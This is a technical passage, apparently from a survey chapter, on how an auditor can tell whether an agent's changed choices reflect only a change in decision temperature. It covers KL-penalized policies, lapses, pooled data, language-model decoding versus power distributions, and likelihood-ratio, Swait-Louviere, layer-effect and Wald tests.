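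### Agents held near a reference policy

Some agents have a default pattern of choice, a *reference policy*, and are penalized for departing from it. Language models trained on human feedback are the main example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that their reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training on example answers. Without the penalty, training can leave the model with a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward.

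The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the reference, multiplied by a weight. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. With $T$ for the weight and $U$ for the reward, its log-odds are

$$\ell(a,b \mid s) = \ell_{\text{ref}}(a,b \mid s) + \frac{U(s,a) - U(s,b)}{T}$$

The weight acts as a temperature only on the part of the log-odds that comes from the reward. As the weight rises, the agent's choices move back toward its default instead of toward equal shares. The next table shows two contrasts when the weight falls from 1 to 0.5.

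| | First contrast | Second contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-odds | −1 | 1 |
| Reward difference | 2 | 1 |
| Log-odds at a weight of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Log-odds at a weight of 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Factor | 3 | 1.5 |
| Factor after subtracting the reference log-odds | 2 | 2 |

An auditor who tests the raw log-odds would conclude that the reward had changed. Subtracting the reference log-odds from both records first gives the correct common factor. Equivalently, the new log-odds are $k$ times the old ones plus $1-k$ times the reference. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this relationship to estimate how a model would behave under a different penalty, given only its current scores and those of the reference model. (For a language model, the penalty concerns whole answers, and the relationship holds only approximately for single tokens.)

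Changing the decoding temperature, unlike changing the penalty, scales the whole log-odds, including the reference part. If the decoding temperature doubled in the example, log-odds of 1 and 2 would become 0.5 and 1. The raw test would correctly give a factor of 0.5 for both, but subtracting the reference first would give factors of 0.75 and 0. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines the two adjustments, using one number to multiply the reference log-odds and another to multiply the reward. An auditor who doesn't know which adjustment changed can fit both numbers, but this adds one more unknown to estimate.

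Subtraction requires access to the reference policy, which the developer of a language model usually has and an outsider often doesn't. A third record can be used instead, provided that the reference and the reward stayed the same throughout. If the weight in the example falls again, to 0.25, the log-odds become 7 and 5. From the first record to the second, the first contrast rose by 2 and the second by 1. From the first record to the third, they rose by 6 and 3, so both rises tripled. The unknown reference cancels out of these rises because it is the same in all three records.

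For some agents, the default itself changes. In models of *rational inattention*, an agent gives up some utility to get information about its options before it chooses. Rawat and Rust describe the version by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which entropy is used to measure this loss of utility and the final choice again follows a softmax rule. The default in this model is how often the agent takes each action on average over all situations, and it depends on how much utility the agent gives up per unit of information.

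Suppose action A is worth 2 more than B in half of all situations and 1 less in the other half. If each unit of information reduces the agent's payoff by 1, the agent chooses A 71% of the time overall. If the reduction is only 0.5, the agent tells the situations apart better and chooses A 57% of the time. An auditor who subtracted the old default from both records would find factors of 1.68 and 2.63 for the two kinds of situation. Subtracting each record's own default gives 2 for both. The auditor must therefore estimate the default separately for each record, and situations must appear in that record as often as the agent normally meets them.

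### Lapses

A *lapse* is a choice made at random, regardless of the action values. A person might press the wrong key, or a software agent might fail to read its options. Even a low lapse rate has a large effect on strong preferences, because an agent with strong preferences would otherwise make almost no mistakes.

Suppose an agent with two actions in each state lapses 5% of the time and then picks either action with equal probability. If its true log-odds are 4 in one state and 1 in another, the log-odds observed in its choices are about 3.12 and 0.94. If the lapses were new, the auditor would see the log-odds multiplied by 0.78 and 0.94, and might infer that the agent had lost interest in the outcomes it used to care about most. However strong its preference, the agent takes the better action at most 97.5% of the time, so the observed log-odds cannot exceed 3.66.

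A steady lapse rate also distorts the observed change in log-odds. If this agent's temperature doubles while it keeps lapsing 5% of the time, the log-odds the auditor observes fall from 3.12 to 1.83 and from 0.94 to 0.47. These are factors of 0.59 and 0.50, although the true factor is 0.5 for both.

To correct for this, the auditor estimates the lapse rate $\varepsilon$ along with the other unknowns and removes its effect before taking log-odds:

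$$P_{\text{corrected}}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a \mid s) - \varepsilon/A}{1-\varepsilon}$$

States where the right choice is obvious are the most informative about $\varepsilon$, because nearly all errors there are lapses. The lapse rate may have changed too, so each record needs its own estimate of $\varepsilon$.

*Epsilon-greedy* agents are a more extreme case. As Rawat and Rust describe them, they take the best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise choose at random among the rest. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such choices show which action is best but not by how much, so the proportionality test can pass for the wrong reason. With two actions per state, an agent with an $\varepsilon$ of 5% has log-odds of 2.94 in favour of the better action in every state. At 10% they are 2.20, so the test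 finds a common factor of 0.75. It would find the same factor even if the agent's rewards had also changed a great deal, as long as the best action in each state stayed the same. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a pass when the log-odds are the same size in every state.

### Other forms of noise

The softmax rule follows from assuming Gumbel shocks, which researchers often do for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive but note that it gives simple formulas, whereas normally distributed (Gaussian) shocks require heavy computation. With Gaussian shocks and two actions, the probability of choosing the better action is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $d$ is the difference in value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in that difference, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

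Halving $\sigma$ doubles $d/\sigma$ in every state but slightly more than doubles the log-odds. Log-odds of 0.16 become 0.32, a factor of 2.00, while log-odds of 1.67 become 3.76, a factor of 2.25. The factor grows with the strength of the preference because extreme errors are rarer under Gaussian noise than under the softmax rule. For weak and moderate preferences, the departure from doubling is small, and an auditor with few observations wouldn't notice it. With a large sample, the plain test would reject a pure change in noise.

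For choices between two actions, the auditor can easily correct for this by converting each probability to $d/\sigma$ with the inverse of $\Phi$ and testing whether the results are proportional. More generally, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* considers agents that receive a bonus for a smooth measure of randomness other than entropy. Each measure has its own transformation, which replaces the logarithm and recovers the scaled values from the probabilities, up to a constant in each state. The auditor has to know which transformation to use.

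An agent may also follow the softmax rule with a different temperature in each state. *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024) models an agent that is unsure how good its actions are and experiments more where it is less sure. Its temperature therefore depends on the state and on its past experience. Suppose the action values are 2, 1 and 0 in both a familiar and an unfamiliar state, and practice halves the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in the familiar state only. The log-odds of the two better actions over the worst then rise from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 in the familiar state, but don't change in the unfamiliar one.

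These changes can be fitted with a separate factor for each state, but not with one common factor. Fitting separate factors uses up one contrast per state, so a state with two actions no longer provides any check and a state with three provides only one. This adaptation would also miss a reward change that made everything in one state matter twice as much. In Ilut and Valchev's model, experience also changes the agent's estimates of the action values, so such a learner will rarely undergo a pure temperature change, even if what it ultimately wants stays the same.

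### Pooled agents and contexts

As the previous section described, pooling dry and rainy mornings can make a commuter look less random when the temperature has risen. Pooling different agents, or contexts that differ in ways the auditor hasn't recorded, causes a similar error even when nobody's preferences conflict. Suppose half the agents in a sample have log-odds of 3 for A over B and the other half are indifferent. Together they choose A 72.6% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.98. If every agent's temperature doubles, the individual log-odds become 1.5 and 0, the pooled share falls to 65.9%, and the pooled log-odds fall to 0.66. The pooled log-odds are therefore multiplied by 0.67, although each agent's own log-odds are multiplied by 0.5.

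Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, explains the underlying problem. Hidden differences between people shrink the log-odds that a researcher estimates, even if they are unrelated to the influence under study. In Mood's simulated data on who goes to university, the estimated effect of IQ on the log-odds grows substantially once the model includes sex, although the average effect of IQ on the *probability* barely changes. If the hidden differences in log-odds have variance $v$, they multiply the estimate by roughly

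$$\sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29 + v}}$$

where 3.29 is the variance of the noise in a two-way softmax choice. A higher temperature shrinks the hidden differences as well, so $v$ falls and there is less shrinkage. The pooled log-odds therefore drop by less than they should. In the example, $v$ falls from 2.25 to 0.56, and the formula predicts an apparent factor of 0.60. That is in the right direction but short of the exact 0.67.

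For many purposes, Mood recommends reporting effects on probabilities, which hidden differences distort much less than log-odds. The proportionality test needs log-odds, so the auditor can't use that solution and has to separate the data by agent and context as well as by state. For a language model, this means repeating exactly the same text.

### Can temperature and preferences be separated in a population?

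Researchers who study travel and consumer choice often have too few choices per person for this. They usually fit a *mixed logit* model, in which everyone follows the softmax rule but preferences vary randomly across the population. Some also let the *scale*, which is one divided by the temperature, vary randomly, hoping to separate differences in how randomly people choose from differences in what they want.

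Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that differences in scale cannot be separated from differences in preferences. A person's choices depend only on the product of their scale and their preference weights. If people differed only in scale, these scaled weights would be perfectly correlated. But an ordinary mixed logit model that lets the weights correlate can already represent this pattern, along with any mixture of scale and preference differences. Adding a random scale only changes the shape of the distribution the model can fit. A better fit may therefore mean that the new shape suits the data, not that people differ in how randomly they choose.

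Hess and Rose show this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in time and cost. When the weights on time and cost followed a normal distribution, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 300 points for one extra parameter. Many researchers would have taken this as strong evidence that people differed in scale. Hess and Rose then used lognormal distributions for both the weights and the scale. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the random scale could no longer give the weights a distribution of a new shape. With correlated weights, the improvement shrank to about 3 points, which they attributed to simulation error, and the estimated spread of the scale was indistinguishable from zero.

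Assuming that people differ only in scale can also distort the results. When Hess and Rose fitted a model with this assumption, the estimated value of an hour of travel time fell from about 38 Danish kroner to under 9.

Hess and Rose report several answers from researchers who model scale explicitly. Louviere and colleagues hold that much of the apparent variation in preferences may be variation in scale. Greene and Hensher interpret their estimates as measuring the two separately. Fiebig and colleagues, who helped develop the leading model with a random scale, concede that the model can also be seen as simply using a more flexible distribution. Hess and Rose don't deny that people differ in scale, and their demonstration with lognormal distributions is hard to rebut for models estimated from choices alone.

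The more convincing reply is to use other information. Some researchers relate the scale to a measurable feature, such as one of the respondent or the choice task. Others estimate it jointly from the choices and a second source of data. Hess and Rose accept both approaches, but warn that a measured feature may also reflect differences in preferences that the model leaves out.

An auditor who compares the same agents before and after a change can better distinguish added randomness from more varied preferences, because the date of each choice is recorded and the auditor can compare each agent with itself. If the two records come from different agents, or if the mix of agents has changed, Hess and Rose's objection applies, because a population that has become more random can produce the same pooled choices as one whose preferences have become more varied.

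## Does it hold for the answers of a language model?

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, called the *prefix*, and each next token is an action. At every step the model computes a score for each token, divides the scores by the decoding temperature and draws a token from the resulting softmax. For any fixed prefix, halving the decoding temperature exactly doubles the log-odds between any two next tokens.

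An auditor usually cares about units longer than a token, such as a complete answer or an order to sell a stock. A change of temperature does not generally multiply the log-odds between these by a common factor, and it can by itself reverse which answer is the most common.

### A reversal with three answers

Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Y is a complete answer, while X continues in two equally likely ways, giving the answers X1 and X2.

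| | Y | X1 | X2 | Log-odds, Y over X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.29 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.346 | 0.346 | −0.12 |
| If the log-odds of whole answers doubled | 0.471 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.58 |

Y is the most common answer at temperature 1, but at 0.5 both X1 and X2 are more common than Y. Each step still follows the rule, since the log-odds of X over Y double from 0.41 to 0.81 and those of X1 over X2 stay at zero. But an auditor who compared whole answers would find that the log-odds of Y over X1 had been multiplied by −0.41, and a negative factor would normally rule out a pure temperature change.

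The lower temperature also makes the answers slightly *more* random, raising their entropy from 1.089 to 1.097 nats, because the model starts with X more often and two answers are still possible after X. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a lower temperature always reduces entropy within a single state, but show that it can increase the entropy of whole sequences.

The cause is the rescaling at each step. The probability of an answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so after a change by the factor $k$ it is

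$$P_k(y) = \prod_t \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})^k}{Z_k(y_{<t})}, \qquad Z_k(y_{<t}) = \sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})^k$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$ and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The log-odds of two answers $y$ and $y'$ become

$$\ln\frac{P_k(y)}{P_k(y')} = k\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y')} + \sum_t \ln Z_k(y'_{<t}) - \sum_t \ln Z_k(y_{<t})$$

A proportionality test accounts for only the first term. The other terms depend on how uncertain the next token was along each answer. When $k$ is above 1, $Z_k$ equals 1 if the next token is certain, and it shrinks as the probabilities become more even. Lowering the temperature therefore gives an extra advantage to answers that pass through uncertain prefixes. In the example this advantage is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which is enough to put X1 ahead of Y. The extra terms cancel if two answers differ only in their last token, or if everything after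 the point where they diverge is certain.

### The power distribution

The third row of the table is an example of a *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete text to the power $k$ and then rescales once, over all texts. This multiplies the log-odds between complete texts by exactly $k$. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the ordinary temperature setting "myopic" because it works on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling draws from the power distribution, and prove that it does not.

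Their proof compares the weight each method gives to a candidate next token. The power distribution raises the probability of every completion to the power $k$ and then adds up the results. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power $k$. With $k = 2$, the power distribution gives X a weight of $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, while low-temperature sampling gives it $(0.3 + 0.3)^2 = 0.36$. Y has only one completion, so its weight is 0.16 either way. The power distribution therefore starts with X 53% of the time, and low-temperature sampling 69% of the time.

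Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive the exact correction in *Scalable Power Sampling*. Multiplying each token's low-temperature weight by the sum of the powered probabilities of its possible continuations gives the power distribution. This sum is 0.5 for X and 1 for Y. If it were equal for all candidate tokens, the two methods would agree at that step. They always agree on the last token, because nothing follows it.

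Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, construct a two-token example for any $k$ above 1 in which the two distributions barely overlap. One first token is fairly unlikely but has a single completion, and the other is likelier but spreads its probability over many completions. Suppose the model starts with *a* one time in eleven and then always finishes the same way, and otherwise starts with *b* and picks one of 10,000 equally likely endings. At a temperature of 0.5, it starts with *a* about 1% of the time, compared with 99% under the power distribution with $k = 2$.

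At temperature 1, the only answer that starts with *a* is 1,000 times as likely as any particular answer that starts with *b*. If halving the temperature doubled the log-odds, it would make the *a* answer a million times as likely, but it makes it only 100 times as likely. An auditor who compared these answers would conclude that the temperature had risen. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case, though a long text can easily have far more than 10,000 possible endings.

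### Answers that follow reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and different lines of reasoning can end in the same answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) therefore writes the probability of a final answer as a sum over all texts that lead to it. Because of this sum, even the power distribution does not multiply the log-odds of *final* answers by a common factor.

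Suppose three lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, lead to answer C, and one with probability 0.4 leads to answer W. The final answer is then C 60% of the time. The power distribution with $k = 2$ gives C a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$ and W a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so C's share falls to 43%. A decoding temperature of 0.5 has the same effect if all four lines of reasoning diverge at the first token and contain no further uncertainty. But if the three lines that lead to C share their first token and diverge later, C's share rises to 69%. The same change in temperature can therefore raise or lower an answer's share depending on where the lines of reasoning diverge, which an auditor who records only final answers can't see.

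Yang and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with a power distribution of exponent 4 on three models and three benchmarks, taking the most common of eight answers each time. The power distribution lowered accuracy in seven of the nine comparisons, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In the setting they examined most closely, it raised the total probability of correct texts but raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more. The same exponent also changed the distribution much more on some problems than on others, so an auditor shouldn't expect final answers to different questions to share one factor.

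Unlike that experiment, the one in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) used the ordinary temperature setting. It measured how often four open models solved coding, mathematics and reasoning questions at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each. On nearly all questions, the model either was always right as the temperature approached zero and got worse at higher temperatures, or was always wrong near zero, improved up to some temperature and then got worse. Some questions of the second type were easy, and the model needed only a little randomness to avoid its wrong default answer.

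An initial rise is consistent with the common-factor rule, under which the share of a second-best option can rise before it falls. But under the rule, an answer that loses at temperature zero can never become the most common one. If the model got a question wrong at temperature zero but solved it more than half the time at some higher temperature, its final answers could not be following the rule.

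The temperature setting often makes little difference to a model's final answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four recent models on 1,094 questions, and the rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. This is an overall rate, so gains on some questions could have cancelled losses on others. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which asked models for numerical ratings, reports that a higher temperature mainly changed the format and length of Mistral's responses and left the ratings largely stable. The effect on final answers therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

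### Recovering the temperature from single tokens

At the level of single tokens, the rule is accurate enough to reveal a hidden setting. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, considered an outsider who knows a model's next-token probabilities at temperature 1 and wants to learn what temperature a text-generation service uses. The outsider sends the same prompt thousands of times, counts the next tokens, and calculates

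$$T = \frac{\ln\big(P(a \mid s)/P(b \mid s)\big)}{\ln\big(P'(a \mid s)/P'(b \mid s)\big)}$$

where $P$ is the known probability and $P'$ the observed share. This is the common-factor formula with a starting temperature of 1, so the result is $1/k$.

Services often also truncate the list of tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and *nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. Naseh and colleagues prove that the formula still works under either method or both together. Truncation multiplies the probabilities of all surviving tokens by the same number, which cancels in their log-odds.

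In tests on GPT-2 with truncation, Naseh and colleagues estimated a temperature of 0.857 when the true value was 0.85. All nine of their estimates in these tests were too high, by about 0.01 at most. For GPT-3 without truncation, they estimated 0.596, 0.701 and 0.795 when the true temperatures were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A thousand queries were too few for an acceptable estimate, but 10,000 were enough. They added the decoding step to the models themselves and did not attack a real service. The calculation assumes that only the temperature differs, and a single pair of tokens isn't enough to test that assumption.

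Truncation can mislead an auditor by making a change of temperature look like some other change. The earlier three-action agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, it never chooses C, because A and B together exceed the threshold. If the temperature doubles, the probabilities before truncation become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. A and B together now fall short of the threshold, so the agent starts to choose C. The log-odds of A over B still halve from 1 to 0.5, as they should when the temperature doubles. An auditor should therefore turn truncation off or use only tokens that were kept in both records.

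An auditor can also estimate the temperature from ordinary text, without repeating a prompt. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, computes the model's scores at every position of a text and looks for the temperature at which the total score of the tokens in the text equals the total that the model predicts. For most models, the estimates were close to the true setting at moderate temperatures but systematically wrong at very low and very high ones. At low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so the method cannot distinguish them. Estimates often failed when a different model scored the text, and for some pairs of models they had almost no relation to the true temperature. An auditor therefore needs the scores of the model that generated the text.

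### What an auditor can compare

The safest comparison uses next-token probabilities on identical prefixes. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) do this to measure how much training has sharpened a model. At each prefix, they take the 200 tokens most likely under the original model and fit a straight line to the new log-probabilities against the old. The slope estimates the common factor.

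An auditor who can see only the model's output can ask for one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, with no reasoning beforehand. The auditor should count "Yes" and "yes" separately if they are different tokens, because adding their probabilities breaks the rule in the same way as adding the probabilities of different lines of reasoning. For an agent that issues commands, the auditor should compare probabilities at the token where the possible commands diverge. If the rest of each command is certain after that token, the log-odds of the whole commands follow the rule too.

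To test final answers given after reasoning, the auditor can run the same questions at several known temperatures, record the share of each final answer, and check whether any single temperature reproduces the unexplained change on all the questions. These shares have to come from the task being audited, since Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature varied considerably from one question to another.

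A different procedure does produce a true change of temperature at the level of final answers. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that drawing $n$ samples and keeping them only if all are identical is the same as raising each probability to the power $n$. So keeping a final answer only when two independent runs agree on it exactly doubles the log-odds between final answers. In the reasoning example, C's share would rise from 60% to 69%, no matter where the lines of reasoning diverge. This is practical only for short answers, since two long texts almost never match.

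Some services don't let users change the temperature. *Expressing Social Emotions* could run one hosted reasoning model only at its default temperature. For such a model, an auditor can still look for a common factor in one-token answers, but can't measure how temperature affects final answers.

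## How is proportionality tested?

An auditor usually has to estimate log-odds from counts of choices. Because of sampling error, the points on a plot of new log-odds against old scatter around a straight line through the origin, even after a pure temperature change. The proportionality test therefore has to check whether the points deviate from such a line by more than chance would explain.

### Three hypotheses

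Suppose the record covers two periods, before and after the change, with $m$ contrasts across $S$ states. The auditor compares three hypotheses that differ in their number of free parameters. The last column of the table gives this number for a commuter with three options on dry and rainy mornings, so $m = 4$ and $S = 2$.

| Hypothesis | Free numbers | Commuter |
|---|---|---|
| One common factor: the old log-odds and a single $k$ | $m + 1$ | 5 |
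| One factor per state: the old log-odds and a $k$ for each state | $m + S$ | 6 |
| No restriction: old and new log-odds all free | $2m$ | 8 |

Each hypothesis is a special case of the one below it. To fit a hypothesis, the auditor picks the free numbers that make the observed choices most probable, which means maximising the *log-likelihood*

$$\ln L = \sum_t \sum_s \sum_a n_t(a \mid s)\,\ln P_t(a \mid s)$$

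where $n_t(a \mid s)$ is how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ during period $t$. A hypothesis with more free numbers never fits worse. The *likelihood-ratio statistic* measures how much better it fits:

$$\Lambda = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{larger}} - \ln L_{\text{smaller}})$$

If the smaller hypothesis is true and there are plenty of data, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Its *degrees of freedom* equal the number of extra free numbers, which is also the average value of $\Lambda$. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a value at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers reject the smaller hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05.

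The main test compares one common factor with no restriction and has $m-1$ degrees of freedom. If it rejects the common factor, the auditor can split the statistic into two parts. The first part compares one common factor with one factor per state. It has $S-1$ degrees of freedom and tests whether the temperature seems to have changed by different amounts in different states. The second part compares one factor per state with no restriction. It has $m-S$ degrees of freedom and tests whether relative preferences changed within states. For the commuter, the first part has one of the three degrees of freedom and the second has two.

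Proportionality can't be tested with a single two-action state. There is only one contrast, so $m-1$ is zero, and $k = \ell'/\ell$ fits any old and new log-odds perfectly. Several two-action states together allow the main test, but not a test of whether preferences changed within states, because $m = S$.

A separate test with one degree of freedom compares the common-factor hypothesis with the same hypothesis at $k = 1$. It checks whether the temperature changed at all, and it makes sense only if the main test has not rejected the common factor.

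Suppose an observer records 1,000 dry mornings in each period. Before the change, the commuter cycles 705 times, takes the bus 260 times and takes a taxi 35 times. Afterwards the counts are 592, 359 and 49, as expected if cycling is worth 0.5 less. The best log-likelihood is −1,539.92 without restrictions and −1,545.37 with a common factor, whose best value is 0.74. The statistic is therefore 10.9 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of 0.001, and the observer rejects a pure temperature change. If the later counts are instead 547, 331 and 122, as expected if the temperature doubled, the statistic is only 0.002. The test of $k = 1$ then gives 79.6, so the temperature clearly did change.

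### Comparing fitted preferences

Most applications come from *discrete choice experiments*, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in features such as price and travel time. The options are rarely the same twice, so researchers assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features and estimate the weights, rather than a separate log-odds for every state. A group that chooses more randomly gets weights closer to zero for every feature.

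Swait and Louviere published the standard way to compare two such sets of weights in 1993. The researcher first fits the two data sets separately and adds up the log-likelihoods. The researcher then multiplies all the features in the second data set by a trial value of the relative *scale* (one divided by temperature) and fits a single set of weights to both data sets. This is repeated over a grid of trial values, and the one with the highest log-likelihood is kept. To test whether the weights are proportional, the researcher uses twice the loss in log-likelihood compared with the separate fits, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are weights. The researcher goes on to test whether the two groups are equally random only if the data pass this first test, by fixing the relative scale at 1 and fitting again.

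In Swait and Louviere's application, people either chose between two options or rated each one as acceptable or not. Bradley and Daly (1994) report in *Use of the logit scaling approach* that the options' features had the same relative importance in both tasks, but the choices were somewhat less random than the ratings.

*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* extends the procedure to four data sets. In it, 230 people in Beijing chose between ways of travelling in four styles of question. Separate models for the four styles had 14 parameters each, 56 in total, while a common model with three relative scales had 17. The test statistic was 29.6 on 39 degrees of freedom for equal preferences (p = 0.86) and 12.4 on three for equal scales (p = 0.006). People's choices were more random, with a temperature about a third higher, in the two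 styles where the same means of transport could appear more than once in a question.

*Taste or Scale?* (2026) tried the procedure on simulated data from 500 patients and 500 caregivers, each of whom chose three times between two cancer treatments and no treatment. The simulation gave both groups the same preferences but different amounts of randomness. The test statistic was 7.87 for a difference in preferences, which was not significant, and 134.1 for a difference in scale, which was highly significant. Both results are correct, but a single simulated data set can't show how often the procedure would go wrong.

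The first of these results shows why the parameter count matters. The treatments had four attributes. If the model had only four weights, the test would have three degrees of freedom, and the statistic of 7.87 would have a p-value of 0.049, just low enough to reject equal preferences. But the model also had a constant for choosing no treatment and parameters for how much preferences varied within a group. If there were two of these variation parameters, the model had seven parameters and the test had six degrees of freedom. The p-value is then 0.25, which agrees with the reported value of more than 0.1.

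As a second check, *Taste or Scale?* compared how much the two groups would pay for each improvement. Willingness to pay is the weight on a feature divided by the weight on cost, so the temperature cancels. None of the differences was significant, though the one for extra months of life came close (p = 0.054).

If the groups' preferences are not proportional, no single number describes how much more random one group's choices are. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* rejected equal preferences in South Africa and Zimbabwe at the first step (test statistic 44.47, p < 0.01), so it analysed the two countries separately and did not test for a difference in scale.

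### Comparing tables of counts

An auditor who observes the same states repeatedly can test proportionality without a formula for value, using a model that sociologists developed for social mobility tables. These tables count people by the class they came from and the class they ended up in. The sociologists wanted to know whether the link between the two was weaker in one country or period than in another. Xie's *The Log-Multiplicative Layer Effect Model for Comparing Mobility Tables* (1992) models the link in each table as a common pattern multiplied by a number specific to that table. Erikson and Goldthorpe published the same model that year under the name "uniform difference".

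R Documentation's *Fitting Log-Multiplicative Uniform Difference/Layer Effect Model* gives the equation. With states as rows, actions as columns and periods as layers, the expected count $F$ is

$$\ln F_{sat} = \lambda + \lambda_s + \lambda_a + \lambda_t + \lambda_{st} + \lambda_{at} + \varphi_t\,\psi_{sa}$$

where $\psi$ is the common pattern and $\varphi_t$ its strength in period $t$. The other terms describe how often each state and each action occurs.

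This isn't quite the common-factor hypothesis, because the term $\lambda_{at}$ lets an action become more or less popular in all states at once. If the commuter came to value cycling 0.5 less on both dry and rainy mornings, the model would still fit perfectly. Sociologists want this freedom, since the number of jobs in each class changes over time for reasons unrelated to mobility. To test for a pure temperature change, the auditor should remove it and fit

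$$\ln F_{sat} = \alpha_{st} + \varphi_t\,\psi_{sa}$$

Here $\alpha_{st}$ only reproduces how often each state occurred. If $\varphi$ is set to 1 before the change, its value afterwards is $k$. The log-odds then have $m+1$ free numbers, as in the common-factor hypothesis. For dry and rainy mornings, this version leaves three degrees of freedom, compared with one in the original.

The original version is still useful for rationally inattentive agents, whose default pattern of choice shifts with the cost of information. The term $\lambda_{at}$ absorbs that shift, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate the default separately.

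The software fits the logarithm of $\varphi_t$, so the factor is always positive. If an agent's preferences have reversed, the estimated factor moves towards zero but cannot become negative, and the resulting poor fit reveals the reversal.

The layer model needs many more observations than Swait and Louviere's procedure because it estimates every contrast separately, but it doesn't rely on a formula that could be wrong. If a formula leaves out something that matters to the agent, and the options on offer differ between the two periods, the fitted weights can change even though the agent hasn't.

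### A test on cross-products

The *Wald test* requires only the observed log-odds and their uncertainty. If $\ell'_j = k\,\ell_j$ for every contrast, then for any two contrasts $j$ and $r$

$$D_j = \ell'_j\,\ell_r - \ell'_r\,\ell_j = 0$$

because $k$ cancels. The auditor picks one contrast $r$ as a reference, computes this cross-product for each of the other $m-1$, and combines them:

$$W = \mathbf{D}^{T}\,\mathbf{V}^{-1}\,\mathbf{D}$$

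$\mathbf{V}$ contains the variances and covariances of the cross-products, which can be approximated from those of the log-odds. For simple counts, the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ have a variance of about $1/n_a + 1/n_b$. If there is a common factor, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. Comparing ratios such as $\ell'_j/\ell_j$ directly is less reliable, because a ratio becomes very uncertain when the old log-odds are near zero.

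In the example where cycling lost value, the log-odds of cycling over the bus went from 1.00 to 0.50, and the log-odds of the bus over a taxi went from 2.01 to 1.99. The cross-product is −0.984 with a standard error of 0.298, so $W$ is 10.9, which equals the likelihood-ratio statistic to one decimal place. *The missing test in survey regression models* (2024) notes that the two kinds of test are equivalent in large samples when the truth is close to the hypothesis being tested.

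The Wald test requires a reference contrast that is clearly different from zero, since otherwise all the cross-products are close to zero whatever the agent did. An action that the agent never took in one period gives infinite log-odds. The cross-products are also zero if $k$ is negative, so the auditor has to check its sign separately.

The Wald test's main advantage is that it can handle choices that are not independent. The likelihood-ratio test counts each choice as separate evidence, but a person who answers fifteen questions, or a software agent that makes fifty decisions in one run, tends to repeat the same quirks. The manual for the statistics program Stata lists models fitted with clustered errors, which allow for such repetition, among the cases where its likelihood-ratio command normally does not run. In a Wald test, the auditor can use a $\mathbf{V}$ that allows for clustering,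 for example by resampling whole runs instead of single choices and measuring how much the cross-products vary.

### Plotting new log-odds against old

A plot shows which contrasts depart from the common factor, unlike a single test statistic. One version puts one group's fitted weights on the horizontal axis and the other group's on the vertical axis. Health researchers call this a "Swait and Louviere plot", as in *Discrete choice experiment to investigate preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation*.

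The weights in *Understanding general practitioner and pharmacist preferences for pharmacogenetic testing in primary care* (McDermott, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) can be compared in this way. In the study, 121 family doctors and 114 pharmacists in Britain each made eight choices between services that use a genetic test to guide prescriptions. By Swait and Louviere's procedure, the two professions differed in both preferences and scale. The table shows the pharmacists' weights divided by the doctors'.

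| Feature of the service | Doctors | Pharmacists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test rather than none | 1.56 | 3.03 | 1.94 |
| Each extra day of waiting | −0.07 | −0.10 | 1.43 |
| Each percentage point of effectiveness | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.09 |
| Each percentage point of side-effect risk | −0.11 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
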